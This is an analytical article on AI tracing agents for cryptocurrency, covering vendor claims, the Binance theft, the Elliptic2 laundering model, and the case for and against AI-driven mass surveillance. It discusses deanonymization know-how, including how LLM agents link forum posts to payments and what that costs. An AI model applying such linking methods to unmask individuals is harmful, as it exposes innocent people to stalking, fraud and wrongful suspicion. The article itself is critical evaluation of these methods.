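People who aren't customers of these companies have fewer options. Iknaio, which builds on open research, offers a free trial of tools that follow payments and write forensic reports automatically. It markets them to professionals and authorities and describes them as automated rather than as AI, but customers can connect them to a language model through MCP, a standard that lets AI programs use other software. Anyone can also use a general-purpose agent with free blockchain explorers, as He and colleagues did in their tests, but the agent would have only public labels.

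### What the companies report about performance

None of these companies appears to have published an error rate for its agents or submitted them to an independent test. There is also little evidence of how much time the agents save. In a testimonial on Chain's product page, Brian Higdon of the payments company MoonPay says the product turned a 45-minute investigation into a five-minute automated task. Chain selected this single case, and Higdon doesn't say whether anyone checked the result. TRM says that its agent traces funds in seconds and that machine learning reduces false positives, but gives no measurements.

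The companies acknowledge that language models make mistakes. In PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Puts AI on the Crypto Crime Beat*, Chainalysis spokesman Marot warned that a model taped onto an existing product is "not necessarily reliable". As a safeguard, both Chainalysis and TRM offer an audit trail, which lets a reviewer retrace the steps behind a finding and spot a payment that the agent misread. But the trail for one case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and a reviewer who reads only the trail may not notice an account that the agent never examined. This gap could be serious, since the specialized agent that Yu and colleagues tested stopped with more than half of its queries unused.

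The agents also depend on the quality of the labels they use. An agent that relies on Chainalysis's labels would miss the same addresses Chainalysis does, including three quarters of BestMixer's, unless it found them another way.

There is better evidence of demand for these products. Torpey reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded TRM a $94.7 million contract in July for tracing software and support. Before the award, ICE asked vendors about using AI for "agentic data retrieval and entity resolution". Chainalysis, which challenged the award in court, described it as the largest federal contract ever for blockchain analytics. *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion* (Roberts, 2026) reports that TRM expected to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue within weeks. Its chief executive, Esteban Castano, said banks and police were eager for the AI tools.

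Jarod Koopman, an IRS official, told Fortune (2026) that the work would be "infinitely more time-consuming" without outside tracing tools. He was talking about tracing software in general, which the IRS has used for over a decade, so his remark isn't evidence about AI agents.

Customers buy these products expecting to save time but, as in the Bitcoin Fog case, wide use is weak evidence of accuracy. Sellers may publish testimonials from investigators whose cases went well and never hear from those who followed a wrong lead.

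### The Binance theft

To present Chain, Chainalysis used its own investigation of the largest cryptocurrency theft so far. At about 4:20 p.m. Eastern time on October 29, 2026, thieves began emptying wallets belonging to the exchange Binance on several ledgers. They took about $6.4 billion.

Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes the first hour of the exploit. The thieves had billions of dollars in stablecoins, which are dollar-pegged tokens that their issuers can freeze. They moved $500 million of these into one wallet and hurriedly swapped $325 million for $285 million worth of ether, which nobody can freeze. The freezes began at 5:14 p.m. By the next morning, Chainalysis had blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, based on activity on the ledgers.

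Chainalysis credits Chain with a much narrower task. The thieves moved money between ledgers using bridges, which take in coins on one ledger and pay out the equivalent on another. To follow the money, a tracer has to match each payment into a bridge with the corresponding payment out. According to Torpey, the investigators asked Chain to find these matches, and one investigator said this had spared them from using explorers, outside data connections or custom scripts.

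The remark suggests they could already do this work with scripts, and in Yu and Knottenbelt's test a plain program did it at least as well as an agent. Chain may well be better than that agent, but Chainalysis doesn't appear to have published how many of Chain's matches were correct. Chain probably helped by saving time, since the money started on nearly a dozen ledgers and spread across tens of thousands of addresses.

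Other parts of the investigation depended on knowledge that Chainalysis already had. Its analysts needed to know which wallets belonged to Binance, and they recognized that one of the attacker's wallets had been funded through Tornado Cash. They presumably attributed the theft to TraderTraitor by comparing it with the group's earlier thefts. That attribution, even if correct, did not identify any individual members of the group.

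In another case, thieves took $387 million from the exchange Bitget in September, and its chief executive, Gracy Chen, blamed hackers linked to North Korea. She cited IP addresses and behaviour patterns as well as on-chain signatures (Greig, 2026, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*). An agent that could search only the ledger would not have found the IP addresses.

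The industry froze billions after the Binance theft. After the Bybit theft of February 2025, before these products existed, tracing companies and police recovered or froze $40 million, according to Communications of the ACM. Chainalysis staff worked around the clock on the Bybit case, and analysts followed the money across 12 ledgers. The types of assets stolen probably explain much more of the difference than AI does. The Bybit thieves took mostly ether and related tokens, while the Binance thieves took billions in stablecoins that issuers could freeze.

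### A learned model tested at an exchange

The best field test of machine learning for tracing predates these agents. In 2024, researchers from Elliptic, MIT and IBM trained a graph neural network to recognize money laundering by the shape of the payment network. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues) describes the model and its data set, Elliptic2.

The data set covers a year of Bitcoin payments among 49 million clusters. Starting from clusters that Elliptic had labelled, a program followed the money for up to six steps until it reached another labelled cluster. If the money went from a criminal source, such as a darknet market, to a legitimate service, such as an exchange, the researchers called the unlabelled clusters in between "suspicious". If it went from one legitimate service to another, they called them "licit". This produced 2,763 suspicious patterns and 119,047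 licit ones, typically made up of three clusters.

The best model used only the connections between clusters, because including amounts, dates and other details would have required too much memory. The table shows its results on the patterns set aside for testing.

| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 245 | 46 |
| Licit | 765 | 11,125 |

Precision was 24 percent and recall 84 percent. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.933, but this version of F1 is the share of patterns classified correctly, and a program that never flagged anything would have scored 0.976. The researchers split the patterns at random, so payments from the same scam could appear in both the training and test data, which may have made the test too easy.

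These scores measure agreement with Elliptic's own labels. For an outside check, the researchers ran the model on unlabeled patterns and chose 52 flagged ones that ended in deposits at one exchange. The exchange reviewed the receiving accounts and found that 14 of the 52, or 27 percent, were potentially involved in illicit activity. Eight of these had a definite link to money laundering or fraud. Less than 0.1 percent of all the exchange's customers were associated with money laundering or fraud.

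The eight definite cases are probably the fairer number to compare with the customer-wide rate. They make up 15 percent of the flagged accounts, still more than 150 times the rate among all customers. The exchange would have had to review more than 8,000 randomly chosen customers to find eight such accounts, so the flagged accounts were very good leads for deciding whom to investigate first.

But the model can't fully explain this difference. In the earlier test, it flagged 84 percent of suspicious patterns and 6.4 percent of licit ones. Suppose it performed equally well on a million deposits, of which 1,000 involved laundering. It would flag about 840 of the laundering deposits and about 64,000 innocent ones, so only 1.3 percent of its flags would be correct. To reach 15 percent, the 52 deposits must have differed from ordinary ones in some other way. Money that arrives through a chain of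 unlabelled clusters may be riskier to begin with, or the researchers may have picked the patterns that the model scored highest. The exchange may also have investigated these 52 accounts more closely than it had most of its customers.

A better comparison would have mixed the 52 deposits with unflagged ones that arrived through similar chains, without telling the exchange which were which. It would also have shown how many launderers the model missed, which a review of only flagged accounts can't show. The test should have included a simple rule too, because many of the flagged patterns contained peel chains, which hand-written rules can also find. Such a rule might have led the exchange to some of the same 14 accounts.

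The exchange found nothing against the other 38 account holders, though it couldn't rule out that some were involved. Peel chains also have innocent uses, such as protecting privacy by not reusing addresses. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) similarly concludes from a 2017 study of payment patterns around exchanges that the network structure of unlabelled transactions is not enough to identify laundering.

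The model flagged likely laundering but did not identify anyone, and the exchange already knew who its customers were. Bellei and colleagues separately investigated who had sent the money into the flagged patterns. They traced at least 60 patterns to one mixer, at least 100 to a bot for anonymous trading, and at least 20 to what they believed was a Russian darknet market. They used the model's flags to choose which patterns to investigate, but identified these sources through open-source research and other standard methods. They give these only as examples and do not say how many sources they failed to identify.

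## What the measurements imply for claims of mass surveillance

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) use its models for mass domestic surveillance. The dispute was mainly about phone location and web browsing records, but payment records raise the same fear that AI can combine records that reveal little on their own.

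### The claim and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full portrait of anyone, without human effort and for huge numbers of people. He noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that mass analysis of such purchased records "was just never useful before the era of AI".

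Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported Anthropic in court. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) gives the example of a data set that tracks thousands of phones without names or numbers. The groups argue that AI can match those phones to names faster than any human. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use language models to unmask dissidents, journalists and activists. Torpey calls the cryptocurrency industry a "complete financial panopticon".

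Some of these sources have a stake in the matter. Anthropic sells the technology whose power Amodei describes, and one of Lermen's co-authors works there. The two groups campaign against surveillance.

Pentagon officials answered mostly with statements about law and intent. Spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal (AP, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*). Emil Michael, a senior official, told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance was "not our business". He also argued that the country already has robust, democratically enacted surveillance laws (Breaking Defense (2026)). The department therefore refused company limits stricter than the law (Fortune (2026)).

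The two sides seem to mean different things by surveillance. Parnell was talking about something illegal, while Amodei was worried about buying and analysing data, which he says is legal. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) supports Amodei on this point, reporting that federal law doesn't limit what the government can do with commercially available data. The New American, a partisan outlet, reports in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* that Michael complained on a podcast that Anthropic didn't want the Pentagon to "bulk collect public information on people" with its AI.

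The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a California judge called this unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Those cases concerned the Pentagon's treatment of a supplier, so they provide no evidence about how well AI can link records.

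There is also a technical case against the claim. *How to Not Get Caught When You Launder Money on Blockchain?* (2020) argues that attempts to trace people on a ledger succeed because of mistakes that users can easily avoid. It concludes that tracing users who follow a few rules requires too much computation and produces too many errors to be feasible.

Applied to payments, the claim that AI enables mass surveillance by linking public data depends on four premises:

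- The data are public.
- The links between records can be found.
- Finding them is cheap enough to do for everyone.
- Whoever uses the results can tolerate the errors.

### Public data and purchased data

Payments on a cryptocurrency ledger are public, but the owners' names usually aren't. Torpey concludes that banks are more private than crypto, because only the bank and those who can compel it to hand over its records can see them. That is true when the person looking is a curious neighbour, but a government with a court order may find the bank record more useful, because it includes the customer's name.

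Much of the data in the Pentagon dispute was also for sale rather than public. ACLU and CDT describe how a company called X-Mode paid app developers to include its code, which collected users' locations. The apps included a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app, and the US military was one of X-Mode's customers. Other agencies bought records that can reveal which websites people visit. For a government, a more accurate premise would be that the data are available without a warrant.

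These purchases also contradict Amodei's remark that such data were never useful before AI. By January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying phone locations for two and a half years. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets an analyst draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and follow one of them when it leaves. If that phone spends every night at the same house, the analyst may need only an address directory to identify its owner.

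The ACLU and CDT cite no test comparing AI with this kind of manual tracing. Their phone example is therefore better evidence that the data are dangerous than that AI makes them dangerous.

### How many links can be found

Whether a person can be linked to a pseudonymous record depends largely on what they have revealed. Knowing the exact amounts, days and tokens was enough to single out over 85 percent of the simulated Celsius depositors, but Smirnov and colleagues stress that people who disclose no such facts are not vulnerable to this attack. Their claim that mixers make the attack impossible is too strong, because many Tornado Cash users made themselves traceable by reusing an address.

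The 2020 paper's argument therefore works better for careful individuals than for whole populations. Hand-written rules left about 65 percent of Ethereum's Tornado Cash withdrawals unexplained, and some of those users had probably taken the precautions the paper refers to. But someone watching millions of people can identify the careless ones and ignore the rest. The ledger is permanent, so one mistake can expose years of earlier payments.

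A watcher who wants to get from someone's forum posts to all of their payments has to succeed at several steps in a row. Two of these have published success rates. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 67 percent of its Hacker News users. Müller and colleagues found that the multi-input rule had a recall of 0.44 on the full clusters of European companies. If both figures applied to the same people, and each person had the same number of addresses, then

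$$0.67\times0.44\approx0.29,$$

so about 29 percent of the targets' addresses would end up under the right name. This leaves out the steps in between, which are to notice that a post mentions a payment and to match it to the right address. Nobody has measured how often both steps succeed for real users. If they worked half the time, the result would fall to about 15 percent.

The calculation only illustrates how losses accumulate, because the two figures come from different populations. The forum users had published links to their LinkedIn pages, so people hiding their identities would be harder to name. The companies kept money in many separate wallets, so a private person's addresses may be easier to group. Using the 69 percent recall Nick measured on private wallets in 2015, the product would be 46 percent. An Ethereum user with a single account needs no clustering. The 29 percent is therefore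 an upper limit only if both figures hold for the people being watched.

### One person compared with everyone

Suppose a program compares what is known about one person with each of the 216,376,711 accounts that had been active on Ethereum by the end of 2024, and wrongly accepts one account in a million. It would produce about 216 wrong candidates. Even if it always found the right account too, an account picked at random from its list would have about a 1 in 217 chance of being the right one.

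To reach a precision of 90 percent, the program could make only about one mistake in two billion comparisons. The BERT4ETH test, which searched for people's second Ethereum accounts, made about 171 million comparisons, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

If the program returned only its best candidate for each person, as most of the tested systems do, the watcher would get at most one wrong account per person. But the right account would have to rank above every similar account on the ledger.

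An ordinary fact about the person helps much more. Knowing the day of one payment typically narrows the candidates to about 240,000 accounts. At the same error rate, the program would wrongly accept 0.24 of them on average, so its precision could rise to about 81 percent. Knowing the hour narrows them to about 14,000 and could raise precision to nearly 99 percent. A database query can apply either filter without machine learning. These precision estimates are somewhat optimistic, because accounts active at the same time may resemble the target in other ways, which would make false matches more likely.

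### When most targets have no match

Mass surveillance also covers many people for whom there is nothing to find, such as those who have no wallet or have never posted under a pseudonym. The Hacker News test included no such people.

The table uses the earlier formula to show what the agent's precision would be if some targets had no match. It keeps the agent's measured rates of 67 percent for correct names and 7.4 percent for wrong ones. How often the agent would name somebody when there is no right answer is unknown, so one column assumes 7.4 percent and the other assumes 0.1 percent.

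| Share of targets with a true match | Precision if 7.4% of the others get a name | Precision if 0.1% of the others get a name |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 38% |

When one target in 100 has a match, the precision could be 8 or 79 percent, depending on a number that the Hacker News test didn't measure. Even if the agent correctly named every person who has a match, the 8 percent would only rise to 12. A developer who wanted to use such an agent on a whole population would do better to teach it when to give no answer.

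### Who has to tolerate the errors

A wrong match may do little harm to the agency conducting the surveillance. According to ACLU and CDT, US border officials use a program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. If a flag is wrong, the agency loses a few minutes, but an innocent driver is searched. The groups also cite a Washington Post investigation that found police ignored standards after facial recognition matches.

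Poor precision is therefore a weak safeguard against surveillance. It matters most where someone can challenge the result, as in a criminal trial. If an agency secretly adds someone to a watchlist, that person may never learn that a program confused them with somebody else.

A careful watcher can treat matches as leads and check them. If an expert needs half an hour per candidate and costs $60 an hour (both assumed figures), checking all 217 accounts from the earlier example would cost about $6,500. Police might pay that in a murder case, but doing the same for a million people would cost about $6.5 billion.

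### What lower cost changes

The best argument for Amodei's claim is that AI makes existing methods cheaper. Lermen and colleagues also see this as the main advantage of their agent.

The table compares the cost of using an expert and using the agent to name people in the Hacker News test. The estimates assume that an expert would need three hours per profile at $60 an hour and would name the same 226 people as the agent. They also assume that the agent costs $2.50 per profile, the midpoint of the reported $1 to $4, and that rechecking each of its 251 answers takes half an hour.

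| Method | Cost for 338 profiles | Cost per correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $60,840 | $269 |
| Agent, answers unchecked | $845 | $4 |
| Agent, expert checks every answer | $8,375 | $37 |

The agent is 72 times cheaper than the expert if nobody checks its work, but about seven times cheaper if an expert does, because the expert's time then makes up 90 percent of the cost. If an expert working alone needed only one hour per profile, the checked agent would be 2.4 times cheaper. The savings are therefore largest for a watcher who doesn't care much about mistakes.

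Even so, the difference in cost between experts and the agent could change who gets watched. Under these assumptions, the $94.7 million of ICE's contract with TRM Labs would pay for experts to investigate about 530,000 profiles or for the agent to process 38 million. An agency that could afford to investigate only suspects could instead run the agent on everyone who posts on a certain forum.

Some methods also work better on large groups. In the Reddit test that matched people's older and newer comments, a language model compared proposed matches two at a time and judged which was more plausible. It did this over 15 rounds to rank all the matches by confidence. The ranking greatly improved recall at high precision. Lermen and colleagues note that the method needs many targets, so it suits an investigation of thousands of people better than a search for one person.

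These savings come from having AI read text. Computers could already group addresses and search for amounts at almost no cost per account, so AI lowers the cost of surveillance most where the useful facts are in posts, messages or documents that somebody previously had to read.

### A state, a tracing company and a stranger

A state that can demand exchange records is best able to identify people and has the least need for AI to do it. The address lists in Müller and colleagues' test show how much data a government can obtain just by requiring companies to report it. AI can still help officials decide which of many payments to ask about.

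Some officials want to connect these records directly to AI. Before ICE awarded its contract, it asked vendors whether investigators could flag wallets and have exchanges notified automatically when the money moved. In a speech in November 2026, which Torpey quotes, Raymond Chan of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority imagined an AI agent that would combine blockchain analysis with exchanges' customer information and rapid freezing of funds. Such a system would have many owners' names from the start, so tests of how well AI can guess them are a poor measure of its power. Legal limits would matter more, but they can be weak. For example, Defense Intelligence Agency staff need only internal approval to search the agency's database of US phone locations.

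A tracing company has labels for wallets but no power to demand records. The labels that Lubbertsen and colleagues tested were nearly always correct, though often incomplete. They can show that a wallet received money from a particular exchange, but the customer's name usually has to come from the exchange. Still, the company sells its data and software in more than 70 countries, so an investigator in any of them can start with labels that took years to collect. AI agents make those labels easier to search.

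A stranger has only public posts, leaks and the ledger. Reading thousands of posts used to take more time than most people would spend on a target, so AI may change the most for strangers, although they still can't ask an exchange whether a match is right. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can prevent such misuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

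A stalker looking for one careful person may therefore identify the wrong one. Scammers have less reason to worry about accuracy, because they can send a fraudulent email to 217 people for almost nothing, even if only one of them owns the wallet. After the Celsius documents came out, Reddit users warned that criminals could work out which named customers still held cryptocurrency. That would take only a simple search of the ledger.
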